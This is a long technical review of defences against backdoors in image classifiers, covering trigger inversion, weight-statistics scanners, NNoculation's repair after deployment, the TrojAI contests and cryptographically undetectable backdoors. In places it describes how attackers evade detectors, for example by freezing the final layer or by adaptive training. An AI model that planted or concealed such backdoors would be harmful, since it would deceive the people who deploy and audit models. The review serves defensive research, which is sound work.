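With ten clean images per class, it sorted 98% of CIFAR-10 models correctly when the attack was BadNets and 93% when it was WaNet. K-Arm, which searches for small patches, scored 100% and 73%. The defender repairs a model by reversing the sign of the masked neurons' outputs. In five tests, this reduced the average attack success rate from 96.8% to under 0.3% with almost no loss of accuracy. An adaptive attacker who trained the network to mix trigger features with ordinary ones reduced detection accuracy to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. That model's clean accuracy was seven points lower than an ordinary BadNet's.

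In a follow-up, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, generalised the formula for the trigger itself:

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\left((1-m) \odot \phi(x) + m \odot \Delta\right)$$

The function $\phi$ converts the picture into another representation, and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. If $\phi$ changes nothing, the formula is the same as in Neural Cleanse. UNICORN trains one network to act as $\phi$ and another as its inverse, so the defender doesn't need to know whether the trigger is a sticker, a colour filter or a warp.

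On one CIFAR-10 network, the triggers that Neural Cleanse recovered worked on 92.4% of test images when the original trigger was a patch, but on only 61.9% when it was WaNet and 55.8% when it reduced colour depth. UNICORN's recovered triggers worked on more than 99% in all three cases. Because its search is so flexible, it might find harmful changes unrelated to the backdoor, so UNICORN also requires a small part of the features to produce the target label even when the rest come from a different image. Without this condition, the average success rate on another network fell from 94.3% to 64.6%. All these figures come from backdoored networks, so they do not show how often the search would succeed on a clean one.

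Other methods can tolerate a poorly recovered trigger or do without labelled images. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense*, Adithya A, Samavedam and colleagues (2025) use Neural Cleanse only to guess the target class, because they consider that guess reliable even when the recovered trigger is not. They then retrain the model on a small clean set, penalizing it when an image's features are shifted from the average of its own class toward the target class. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) uses about 1,000 unlabelled images unrelated to the task to check versions of CLIP that an outside firm has adapted by tuning only the text prompts. For each possible target class, it searches for a faint pattern over the whole image instead of a small patch.

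### Checking the last layer in a millisecond

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competitions, but it is slow. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, which avoids searching for a trigger by examining only the weights and biases of the final layer. It needs no images or graphics processor.

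The final layer computes the score of class $i$ as $z_i = w_i^\top a(x) + b_i$. While the network is learning a backdoor, the gradient for a triggered image with target $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - 1)\, a(T(x))$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives to the target. This probability starts low, so each training step adds a multiple of the triggered image's features to $w_t$. Depending on the trigger and the architecture, the target class may end up with larger weights, a larger bias or an oddly shaped distribution of weights.

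DFBScanner computes up to 62 statistics of these numbers for each class and combines them into one score per class. It then uses cosine similarity to compare the list of scores with the average list from clean models, and flags the model if the similarity is too low. The class with the highest score is the suspected target.

Yu and colleagues report that the method detected 97.17% of 1,200 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of 210 clean ones, in about 1 millisecond per model, excluding loading time. On their full collection of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the detection rate was 97.22%, but the false alarm rate rose to 4.19%. Detection was weakest for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, at 66%.

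On the smaller collection, Neural Cleanse found all 20 backdoored digit models, but only 53% of those for CIFAR-10, 54% for German signs and 70% for Tiny-ImageNet. It took over six minutes for each CIFAR-10 model and would need more than a day to search all the classes of a Tiny-ImageNet model. Yu and colleagues give its overall detection rate as 45.33%, although their figures for the four datasets work out at about 58%. At either rate, it seems unreliable for identifying the target class across all kinds of trigger. FeatureRE found only 43.67%, far below what its inventors had reported, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the models and settings.

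DFBScanner is fast only after a lot of preparation. Yu and colleagues chose its statistics and thresholds using 160 clean and 864 backdoored reference models, and the best results required separate settings for each combination of architecture and dataset. They also tried comparing models with one another, without using reference models to set the threshold. When they mixed three backdoored models in with the clean ones for each combination, this approach found 51 of the 54 backdoored models and flagged no clean ones. The approach suits a repository that holds many similar models, most of them clean.

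When backdoors are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. If 10 of 10,000 models in a repository were backdoored, the fast scan would raise about 10 correct alarms and 419 false ones at its rates from the full collection. The repository's operators could use the scan to choose which models to examine with trigger inversion.

An attacker can evade DFBScanner by training a clean network, freezing its final layer and planting the backdoor in the earlier layers. The scanner then caught only 11.7% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 2.5% of those trained on German traffic signs. This method lowered clean accuracy by two to three percentage points and attack success by eight to nine.

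## NNoculation and repair after deployment

Fine-Pruning and most trigger searches run before a model is deployed, when the defender has only clean images and must guess what the trigger looks like. In *NNoculation*, Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out that an attacker cannot use a backdoor without showing the trigger to the deployed model. A defender who picks out even some of the triggered images has much less to guess. NNoculation is mainly a defence, although it introduces new attacks for its tests and papers on backdoors often cite it beside attacks such as BadNets.

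As in Fine-Pruning, the defender starts with a downloaded model and a small set of clean, labelled images. After deployment, the defender also sees every image the model receives, but not its correct label.

### Retraining on noisy images

In the first stage, before deployment, the defender makes noisy copies of the clean images by replacing between 10% and 60% of the pixels, chosen at random, with random values. The network then trains on both versions with the correct labels. A trigger also changes part of a picture, so training on random changes may teach the network to rely on the rest of the image. The defender also raises the learning rate so that each training step changes the weights more, to move them away from the values that produce the backdoor.

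Too much noise or too high a learning rate ruins accuracy. Veldanda and colleagues don't have the trigger, so they can judge settings only by accuracy on clean images. They train a network for each combination of noise and learning rate and discard those that lose more than 3 percentage points of that accuracy. From the networks with the highest remaining learning rate, they choose the one trained with the most noise.

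One network for German traffic signs started at 91.34% on the validation images, so the minimum was 88.34%. At five times the original learning rate, no network reached it. At four times, only the network with 60% noise did, with 88.46%. Accuracy varied irregularly as the noise increased, so luck probably played a part in this choice.

On a face recognition network with sunglasses as the trigger, the first stage, which combines noise with a higher learning rate, cut the attack success rate from 99.98% to 35.22%. Retraining with noise alone left it at 71.71%, with the higher learning rate alone at 75.29%, and with neither at 98.14%. With lipstick as the trigger, however, noise alone worked better than the combination, leaving a success rate of 24.3% rather than 32.34%. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) also relies on the learning rate. It proposes switching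 between a high rate, to make the network forget the trigger, and a low one, to preserve accuracy on clean images.

### Learning the trigger from quarantined images

In the second stage, the old network and the repaired one both classify every incoming image. If they disagree, the system quarantines a copy of the image. Triggered images often cause a disagreement, because the old network gives them the attacker's label and the repaired one frequently does not. The system always returns the repaired network's label and uses the old network only to find suspicious images.

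The quarantined images have no labels, so the defender cannot retrain on them directly. Veldanda and colleagues instead learn how to add the trigger to clean images, whose labels they know. They use CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* to convert one kind of picture into another, such as horses into zebras. It needs a collection of each kind, but no matching pairs.

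CycleGAN trains four networks together. Here, a generator $G$ turns clean images into ones that resemble the quarantined images, and a second generator $R$ does the reverse. Two further networks, called discriminators, learn to tell real images of each kind from generated ones, while the generators learn to fool them. Fooling the discriminators is not enough, since $G$ could turn a photograph of Alice into a convincing picture of Bob in sunglasses. The label "Alice" would then be wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a penalty when a picture does not survive the round trip:

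$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\|R(G(x)) - x\|_1\right] + \mathbb{E}_y\left[\|G(R(y)) - y\|_1\right]$$

Here $x$ is a clean image, $y$ is a quarantined one, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ sums the absolute differences between pixel values. If $G$ discards Alice's features, $R$ cannot easily restore them, so the easiest way to keep the penalty low is usually to add the sunglasses and leave the face unchanged.

Veldanda and colleagues start this training when the quarantine holds 200 images, and use 500 clean images as the other collection. They then run clean images through $G$, keep the correct labels, retrain both networks on the originals and the outputs, and redeploy them. If the attacker switches to another trigger, the quarantine fills again and the defender repeats the process.

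NNoculation also tried subtracting the average clean image from the average quarantined image. This worked for triggers added at a fixed position, but poorly for triggers whose position varied from image to image.

The sunglasses network recognises 1,283 people. To test a larger task, Veldanda and colleagues also planted a backdoor, triggered by a red square, in an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes.

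| | Faces: clean accuracy | Faces: attack success | ImageNet: clean accuracy | ImageNet: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 97.89% | 99.98% | 71.88% | 100% |
| After the first stage | 94.18% | 35.22% | 69.14% | 43.45% |
| After the second stage | 92.03% | 0% | 68.27% | 0% |

### Attacks with several triggers

Veldanda and colleagues describe three of their test attacks as new. Two of them use lipstick, an eyebrow highlighter and sunglasses on faces as triggers, any one of which sets off the backdoor. The triggers all lead to the same person's name in one attack and to three different names in the other. Wang, Yao and colleagues had already tested Neural Cleanse on networks with several triggers, so these two attacks are new mostly in using everyday objects.

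In the third attack, a CIFAR-10 network gives the target label only when a picture contains both a yellow triangle and a red square. A defender who recovers just one of the shapes has therefore not found a working trigger.

### Comparison with Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse and STRIP

Veldanda and colleagues tested the defences on eight backdoored networks. In the table, STRIP's figures are the share of triggered images it failed to flag while rejecting 5% of clean ones. All other figures are attack success rates. For networks with three triggers, each figure is for the trigger that worked best against that defence. An asterisk means that Neural Cleanse was given the attacker's target class as help.

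| Trigger and task | No defence | NNoculation, first stage | NNoculation, both stages | Fine-Pruning | Neural Cleanse | STRIP: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, each digit becomes the next | 95.9% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | failed | 98.4% |
| Triangle and square together, CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 4.4% | 2.3% | 42.3% | 99.8%* | 22.2% |
| Post-it note, German signs | 99.8% | 13.4% | 0% | 24.1% | 12.4% | 90.3% |
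| Photo filter, German signs | 90.1% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 29.0% | 98.3% |
| Sunglasses, faces | 100% | 35.2% | 0% | 30.1% | 38.1%* | 7.6% |
| Lipstick, faces | 91.5% | 32.3% | 0% | 1.7% | 28.4%* | 16.1% |
| Three triggers, one target, faces | 100% | 36.5% | 1.9% | 68.3% | 8.7%* | 53.7% |
| Three triggers, three targets, faces | 100% | 30.0% | 1.2% | 13.8% | 95.7%* | 44.3% |

Neural Cleanse found the target class by itself in only two of the eight networks. Veldanda and colleagues supplied it in five others, an advantage Neural Cleanse would not have in ordinary use. NNoculation had a different advantage, because its second stage learned from triggered images, since 20% of the incoming images carried a trigger, while Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse had only clean ones.

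NNoculation's first stage alone is therefore the fairer comparison with Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse. It had higher clean accuracy than Fine-Pruning on all eight networks, but a lower attack success rate on only five. Neural Cleanse did slightly better than the first stage on the Post-it note trigger, with higher accuracy and a lower attack success rate. That trigger is small and has one target, which fits Neural Cleanse's assumptions well.

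The first row reports an all-to-all test, which Gao and colleagues left out when they proposed STRIP. In this test, STRIP missed nearly every triggered digit. Veldanda and colleagues also say that STRIP classifies 1,000 images for each one it checks. That overstates the computation needed in some settings, since Gao and colleagues needed only ten blends for traffic signs.

The figures for Fine-Pruning depend heavily on tuning. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) lists a sunglasses network with the same starting accuracy and attack success rate as the one in the 2021 comparison. Fine-Pruning left that network with an attack success rate of 95.97% and a clean accuracy of 97.18%. In the 2021 comparison the figures were 30.12% and 91.40%, so the repair removed much more of the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by about 6.5 points instead of 0.7. Veldanda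 and Garg also found that changing how the attacker trains the sunglasses backdoor can defeat Fine-Pruning, because clean faces then activate the trigger neurons too.

### ABS and MNTD

Veldanda and colleagues tested two other methods separately because they only detect whether a model contains a backdoor. One is *ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation; Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which looks for single neurons that can produce a label by themselves. It runs a clean image through the network, holds the other neurons in a layer at their usual outputs, and varies one neuron's output while recording every class score.

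Suppose a neuron normally outputs 20, and raising its output to 70 makes the score for "car" far higher than any other, whatever the picture shows. The neuron may be part of a backdoor, but a neuron that detects wheels might behave in a similar way. The program therefore searches for an input pattern that raises the neuron's output to 70, and reports a backdoor if adding this pattern to clean images of other classes makes the network label them "car".

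Liu, Lee and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned models and 144 clean ones. In most settings it detected over 90% of the trojaned models, using one clean image per class. Veldanda and colleagues could try ABS on only one network, because the available program worked only on CIFAR-10 and one architecture. ABS did not detect that network's backdoor, which required both a triangle and a square as its trigger. Veldanda and colleagues attribute the failure to ABS's assumption that one neuron controls the backdoor, but Liu, Lee and colleagues had already said that combinations of triggers were beyond its scope.

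Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) trains a classifier to detect backdoors in other models. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) built 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored models with randomly chosen triggers for each task. They fed ten inputs to every model and trained a small network to tell from the outputs whether a model had a backdoor. At the same time, they used gradient descent to adjust the ten inputs so that the outputs of clean and backdoored models would differ as much as possible. A user can then test a new model with ten queries, without seeing its weights.

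In its developers' own tests, MNTD had an average area under the curve of over 97%. This means a randomly chosen backdoored model had about a 97% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen clean one. When MNTD was tested on the eight networks of Veldanda and colleagues, it gave a backdoor probability close to 100% for two of them, the digits network and the Post-it note network. It gave the triangle-and-square network a probability of 0% and the other five between 49% and 60%.

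Veldanda and colleagues suspect that MNTD works mainly on small networks. The CIFAR-10 models in the original tests were indeed simple, with an accuracy of about 61%. However, Veldanda and colleagues report no scores for clean networks, so it is hard to know whether a score of 60% is suspiciously high or ordinary.

### How much triggered traffic the repair needs

The share of triggered images in quarantine depends on how often the attacker uses the trigger. After the first stage, about 35% of faces with sunglasses still receive the attacker's label, so roughly 65% cause a disagreement. Clean faces cause some too. The two networks differ by 3.7 points in accuracy, so they must disagree on at least 3.7% of clean images. Assume 5%. If a share $p$ of the incoming images is triggered, the triggered share of the quarantine is

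$$\frac{0.65\,p}{0.65\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

| Triggered images per 1,000 inputs | Triggered images quarantined | Clean images quarantined | Triggered share of quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 130 | 40 | 76% |
| 40 | 26 | 48 | 35% |
| 20 | 13 | 49 | 21% |

When 20% of incoming images carry the trigger, three quarters of the quarantined images show it, and CycleGAN has a clear pattern to learn. At 4%, about two thirds of the quarantined images are ordinary faces that the networks happen to classify differently, so a generator can imitate much of the quarantine without adding the trigger sunglasses.

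This fits what Veldanda and colleagues observed. On the sunglasses network, the attack success rate fell almost to zero once more than about 4% of the inputs carried the trigger. At about 6%, the generator began to insert sunglasses well. They tested this range on only one network. A first stage that removed more of the backdoor would quarantine more triggered images.

Under the same assumptions, if 20% of inputs contain the trigger, the quarantine reaches 200 images after about 1,180 inputs, by which time about 83 triggered images have received the attacker's label. At 4%, it takes about 2,700 inputs, and about 38 attacks succeed. Training CycleGAN then takes roughly five hours on one graphics processor, during which the first repaired network stays in service.

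Veldanda and colleagues argue that a cautious attacker gains little, because the attack success rate multiplied by the share of triggered inputs stays small. The argument is reasonable for an attacker who needs many errors, such as someone evading an image filter, but much less reassuring for a face recognition lock or a car approaching a stop sign, where one error may be enough. An attacker who shows the trigger once faces only the first stage, which left success rates of 35% for the sunglasses and 43% on ImageNet.

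### Accuracy, clean images and adaptive attackers

The full repair lowered clean accuracy by an average of 3.5 points across the eight networks. The 3-point limit applies only to the first stage, and the sunglasses network lost 5.9 points in total, with its error rate on ordinary faces rising from 2.1% to 8.0%. Such a loss would be hard to justify for a user whose network had no backdoor. An average can also hide large losses for particular people or classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes average clean accuracy from how well a repair preserves the model's ordinary performance.

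The repair also needs enough clean images. When the sunglasses network's clean set was cut from nine images per person to about two, the final attack success rate was 33.71% and clean accuracy was 85.58%. With a similar cut for the ImageNet network, from 25 images per class to about six, the final attack success rate was still 0%.

If the first stage fails, the second may fail too, though it does not always. In one test, Veldanda and colleagues left both the noise and the higher learning rate out of the first stage. The Post-it backdoor still worked 98.34% of the time after that stage and 74.54% after the second. The sunglasses backdoor worked at nearly the same rate after the weakened first stage, but only 4.82% of the time after the second.

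An attacker who knows about NNoculation could therefore try to make the backdoor survive the first stage. Veldanda and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the attacker's training images, as the defence does, and the full repair still brought every attack success rate below 4%. They also tested an attacker who saves a trigger for later. The attacker first used the lipstick and eyebrow highlighter triggers, and the first round of repair reduced both success rates to 0%. It also reduced the success rate of the unused sunglasses trigger from about 14% to 6.67%, and a second round reduced it to 0%.

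The NNoculation paper calls its defense "immune" to these two attacks and leaves more advanced ones to future work. An attacker might, for example, send many odd but harmless images to fill the quarantine, or show a decoy trigger so that CycleGAN learns the wrong pattern. The paper doesn't test either of these, or backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights.

### Later methods that use captured triggers

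No test of NNoculation by other researchers has been found. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023), for example, compares a new detector with Neural Cleanse, STRIP and several other methods, but not with NNoculation. In *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing*, Guan, Liang and He (2023) write that no earlier method had repaired a model at test time, although NNoculation had done so two years before.

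Guan and colleagues collect 100 unlabelled inputs, some of them triggered, and need no clean images or CycleGAN. For each input, they prune the neurons it activates most and count how many predictions change across the batch. If the input is triggered, pruning tends to disable the backdoor, so the predictions for the other triggered images change too. They treat the six inputs that cause the most changes as triggered.

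They then estimate how much each neuron contributes to the backdoor, using the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. For neuron $i$ it is

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[V(S_\pi \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is a random ordering of the neurons, $S_\pi$ is the set of neurons after $i$ in that order, and $V$ is the network's performance when only the neurons in the set remain. They calculate it once with the attack success rate as $V$ and once with accuracy, taking the old network's own predictions as the labels. They prune the neurons that matter most to the attack and least to accuracy.

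With 10% of the inputs triggered, this reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on a CIFAR-10 network from 88.18% to 2.32%, and clean accuracy from 92.31% to 89.67%. When only 1% of the inputs were triggered, they pooled 2,000 images and added a second detector. The success rate fell to 5.70%, but clean accuracy fell to 84.50%. The method loses considerable accuracy in this case but still works with less triggered traffic than NNoculation seems to need, although the two papers used different networks and mostly different triggers.

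Captured images can also help protect other models. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) splits each captured image into a clean picture and a trigger, then uses the results to build a scanner for the same type of attack. It needed only ten triggered images per attack. In a test on 20 clean models and 20 with WaNet backdoors, the scanner classified 95% correctly, compared with 65% for both Neural Cleanse and ABS. Someone still has to notice the first attack and save the images, which a quarantine like NNoculation's could supply.

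*Kill it with FIRE* (2026) uses directions in the network's activations to recover an image's correct label while the model is running, without waiting for retraining. It assumes that a detector has already flagged the image and that the system must return some label, as a car's sign classifier must. The method can help from the first flagged image, but it does nothing for triggered images that the detector misses.

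## How defences performed in comparative tests

Most of the figures so far come from the people who invented each defence, using models and settings they chose. When other researchers repeated the tests, the results were often worse. FeatureRE, for example, did far worse in the DFBScanner comparison than in its inventors' tests. Much larger bodies of evidence are now available in the survey of 183 defences by Abad and colleagues (November 2025) and the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme (January 2026).

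### What 183 papers had tested

Abad and colleagues collected the papers on backdoor defences from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, and added Fine-Pruning and STRIP because many later papers use them as baselines. Researchers had tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and is much harder. BadNets and blended patterns were the most common attacks, while clean-label attacks were rare. The five most common attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier.

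About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (roughly 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). The rest don't show whether the defence would survive an attacker who had read the paper, and pruning, STRIP and DFBScanner all became much less effective in such tests. Fewer than half of the papers reported accuracy on clean inputs, which matters because a defence can always lower the attack success rate by ruining the network. About 5% reported the defence's running time.

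### The same defences on three datasets

Abad and colleagues then tested 15 of the defences in more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used three convolutional architectures and a vision transformer, and poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training images. The five attacks were BadNets, a blended pattern, WaNet, the clean-label attack Narcissus, and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing.

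Three defences stood out on at least one dataset:

- NAD (Neural Attention Distillation) repairs a finished network. The defender fine-tunes a copy on a few clean images, then trains the original so that its layers concentrate on the same parts of each picture as the copy's layers do.
- PDB (Proactive Defensive Backdoor) works during training, when the defender plants a second backdoor that changes every label in a known, reversible way. In use, the defender adds the secret trigger to each incoming picture to override the attacker's, then converts the network's answer back to the ordinary label.
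- MetaSift searches a suspect training set for a subset without poison. It relies on the tendency of a network trained only on clean images to predict the labels of poisoned ones badly.

On MNIST, NAD and PDB kept accuracy at 92–99% and cut the attack success rate to 10–18%. The table shows averages for the two harder datasets with 1% of the training images poisoned. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to a small part of the network and then replaces that part.

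| Defence | CIFAR-100: attack success | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| PDB | 36.7% | 64.8% | did not finish | did not finish |
| MetaSift | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1% | 55.2% | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| Spectral Signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% | 16.0% |

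Only MetaSift kept both accuracy and protection on ImageNet-1K, where undefended, unpoisoned networks averaged about 69% accuracy. NAD's accuracy there was no better than random guessing among the 1,000 classes. But MetaSift left networks nearly useless on CIFAR-100, the easier task, so it is hardly a general solution. It is unclear why it did worse there. The averages also leave out failed runs, which makes small differences between rows unreliable.

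NAD and PDB performed better against simple triggers than they did on average on CIFAR-100. Against some localised or additive triggers, they cut the attack success rate to 1% or less while keeping accuracy at 60% to 70%. By contrast, a filter based on clustering left BadNets, the oldest of the five attacks, with a success rate of 93.8%.

The poisoning rates used in the tests put some defences at a disadvantage. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a dirty-label attack at a rate of 1% adds 500 mislabelled images to the target class, as many as it has real ones. At 20% it adds 10,000. Spectral Signatures relies on poisoned images being a minority of their class. With this defence, the average attack success rate was 41.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 95.3% at 20%.

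Some of the attacks were weak even without a defence. WaNet succeeded on only 34% to 48% of triggered CIFAR-100 images, compared with 99.55% on CIFAR-10 in its inventors' tests. Narcissus's success rate stayed below 2% on MNIST and ImageNet-1K. On ImageNet-1K, even poisoning a whole class affects only about 0.1% of the images.

The clean-label results come only from CIFAR-100. Without a defence, Narcissus succeeded on 47% to 84% of triggered images. The defences MetaSift and AIBD suppressed it only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace gave the best compromise, with an attack success rate of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%, some 27 points below the undefended average. Abad and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and a third detector on sets of ten poisoned models. The detectors found successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors in several architectures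 but missed successful Narcissus backdoors.

Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. But a defender facing an unknown attack has no obvious way to choose better settings, so the defaults are a reasonable test of what a user would get. They also repeated one BadNets experiment ten times. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. Many papers report only a single run, which can make a defence look much better or worse than it is.

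### TrojAI's hidden models

In the TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, contestants never saw the models used to score them, a safeguard that conference papers lack. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the contests, about half of them with backdoors. After each round was built, they published some of its models, identifying which had backdoors, and kept the rest on NIST's servers. Teams uploaded their detection programs, and NIST ran them offline on the hidden models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Research groups outside the programme could also enter.

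This prevented teams from inspecting the test models by hand. Teams could still submit a new version of their program roughly every 12 hours and keep any change that raised the score, so NIST held back another set of models to measure how much teams had tuned their programs to the test.

The early image rounds used artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. Triggers were coloured polygons or filters that altered the colour of the whole picture, and one model could have up to four triggers. Some worked only on signs of one class, in one position or in one colour. NIST discarded inaccurate models and, in some rounds, trained the others to resist adversarial examples, so that the contest would test for backdoors and not for poor training. Reese and colleagues write that false positives were still a major problem throughout, because detectors kept mistaking ordinary misclassification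 for backdoors.

The main score was eventually the area under the curve (AUC), which MNTD's developers also used. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the four image-classification rounds from June 2020 to February 2021, the best trigger-inversion programs scored between 0.91 and 0.93, and in September 2022 the best scored 0.86. The details of the program mattered a great deal, as three teams using trigger inversion in February 2021 scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

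A program can have a good AUC and still give misleading probabilities. In August 2020, one team had an AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19. Lower cross-entropy is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. A program that answered "50%" for every model would have scored about 0.69.

### Trigger inversion and weight analysis

The other main approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical differences in the weights, as DFBScanner does. Although Reese and colleagues favour trigger inversion overall, the scores from three later rounds show that the ranking depends on the models:

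| Round | Best reported AUC, trigger inversion | Best reported AUC, weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The program that scored 0.99 treated every weight as a separate measurement, picked the thousand or so that best separated clean from backdoored training models, and fitted a linear classifier to them. This requires a weight at a given position to have the same function in every model. That holds when developers fine-tune many models from one pre-trained network, as was usual in the later rounds, but not when they train models from scratch, because equivalent neurons then end up in different positions.

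A further test supports this explanation. On digit classifiers trained from random weights, the linear program scored 0.54. Sorting the numbers in each block of weights by size, which removes the effect of neuron order, raised the score to 0.87. On one architecture from the September 2022 round, the same sorting lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.80 because the positions of the weights held useful information.

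Weight analysis suits a defender who has many clean and backdoored models derived from the same network as the suspect one. It is fast once trained, but its signal weakens in larger models, which can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. Trigger inversion needs fewer reference models and produces a trigger that the defender can test, but it takes much longer to run. In the first object-detection round, existing inversion programs would have needed about 50 hours per model, but the time limit was ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts reduced this to a few hundred seconds by focusing on the most promising pairs of classes and regions of the picture.

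Neither approach was tested against an attacker who had studied the submitted programs. In separate work, one TrojAI team used an attack named GRASP to show that an attacker can evade gradient-based trigger inversion by altering how the model's output changes around triggered inputs.

### Why complete removal remains unsolved

From 2024, TrojAI also ran contests in repairing models. The main score, fidelity, multiplies the share of the attack that the repair removes by the share of clean accuracy that it keeps:

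$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

A repair that lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 90% scores $0.9 \times 0.947 \approx 0.85$. This score is respectable, but one in ten triggered images still fools the classifier, which is too many for a face recognition lock.

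In the image-classification round, pruning weights scored 0.52. It left an attack success rate of 24% and reduced accuracy to 51% in models that had never had a backdoor. The research institute SRI did far better with a second network, trained on other backdoored models, that corrects a classifier's activations as each picture passes through. The attack success rate fell to 7% with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the backdoor is still in the weights and will work again if anyone runs the classifier without the correction.

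Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor, preserve the model's ordinary performance, and be certain that the backdoor is gone. Removal is difficult partly because the same neurons can serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task, as the adaptive attack on Fine-Pruning showed. It is also hard to verify. NIST could calculate fidelity because it had planted the triggers and kept a set of triggered images. A real defender can test only the triggers they have found, and one of the Neural Cleanse experiments showed that a repair can disable the recovered trigger but not the attacker's own.

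### Triggers that nobody planted

Even a detector that reliably finds working triggers would not show that somebody had tampered with the model. TrojAI's researchers found that models can also develop such weaknesses, which they called "natural trojans", when they learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker who discovers one can exploit it much like a planted trigger, just as an adversarial patch can control an untampered network.

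Natural triggers were common in the second TrojAI round, whose models had not had adversarial training, and they caused many false alarms. The Purdue team wrote a program called Ex-Ray to filter them out. It takes clean pictures of two classes, say cats and dogs, and looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations can be swapped between the classes to make the network label cats as dogs and dogs as cats. These neurons represent what distinguishes the two classes. Ex-Ray then makes the same comparison between cats with and without the suspected trigger. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the trigger works by imitating ordinary dog features, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS by 17% to 41%.

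Ex-Ray's check relies on the attacker's trigger having different features from the target class. Narcissus computes a trigger that resembles the target class, so Ex-Ray might well misclassify it as natural. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* made a similar point about training sets.

A user who only wants a safe model may care little whether a trigger was planted or arose naturally, because both need repair. But a working trigger is only evidence of a vulnerability, so accusing a supplier of sabotage requires further evidence, such as poisoned images in the training set, weights that differ from a surviving original file, or records of who changed what.

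### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The contests measured how well detectors find the kinds of backdoor that NIST planted. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves two results about what a malicious trainer who knows cryptography could hide from any detector.

One backdoor construction assumes only a secure digital signature scheme, where the holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The malicious trainer adds a component to the classifier that checks the fine detail of the input for a valid signature and changes the label if it finds one. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the outputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. However, someone who can read the network's internals might notice the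 component that checks signatures.

The stronger result covers testers who have the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to models that compute many random functions of the input, called random features, and train only the weights that combine them. The attacker follows the prescribed training program on the prescribed data, but draws the random numbers from a rigged source that contains a hidden pattern. To distinguish these numbers from properly drawn ones, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For one type of feature, the problem is continuous learning with errors, which requires finding a hidden direction in noisy data. An audit of the code and the data would therefore find nothing wrong. To rule out this attack, the auditor would also need to control the source of randomness.

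Goldwasser and colleagues call their findings "decisive negative results" for current ways of holding an outside trainer accountable. If their assumptions hold, the results rule out a universal detector, but they do not show that every backdoor is undetectable. The stronger result does not extend to the deep convolutional networks in the TrojAI contests, which learn their own features. An AUC of 0.93 in those contests is compatible with the theorem because NIST planted its image backdoors by poisoning the training data, without trying to hide them cryptographically.

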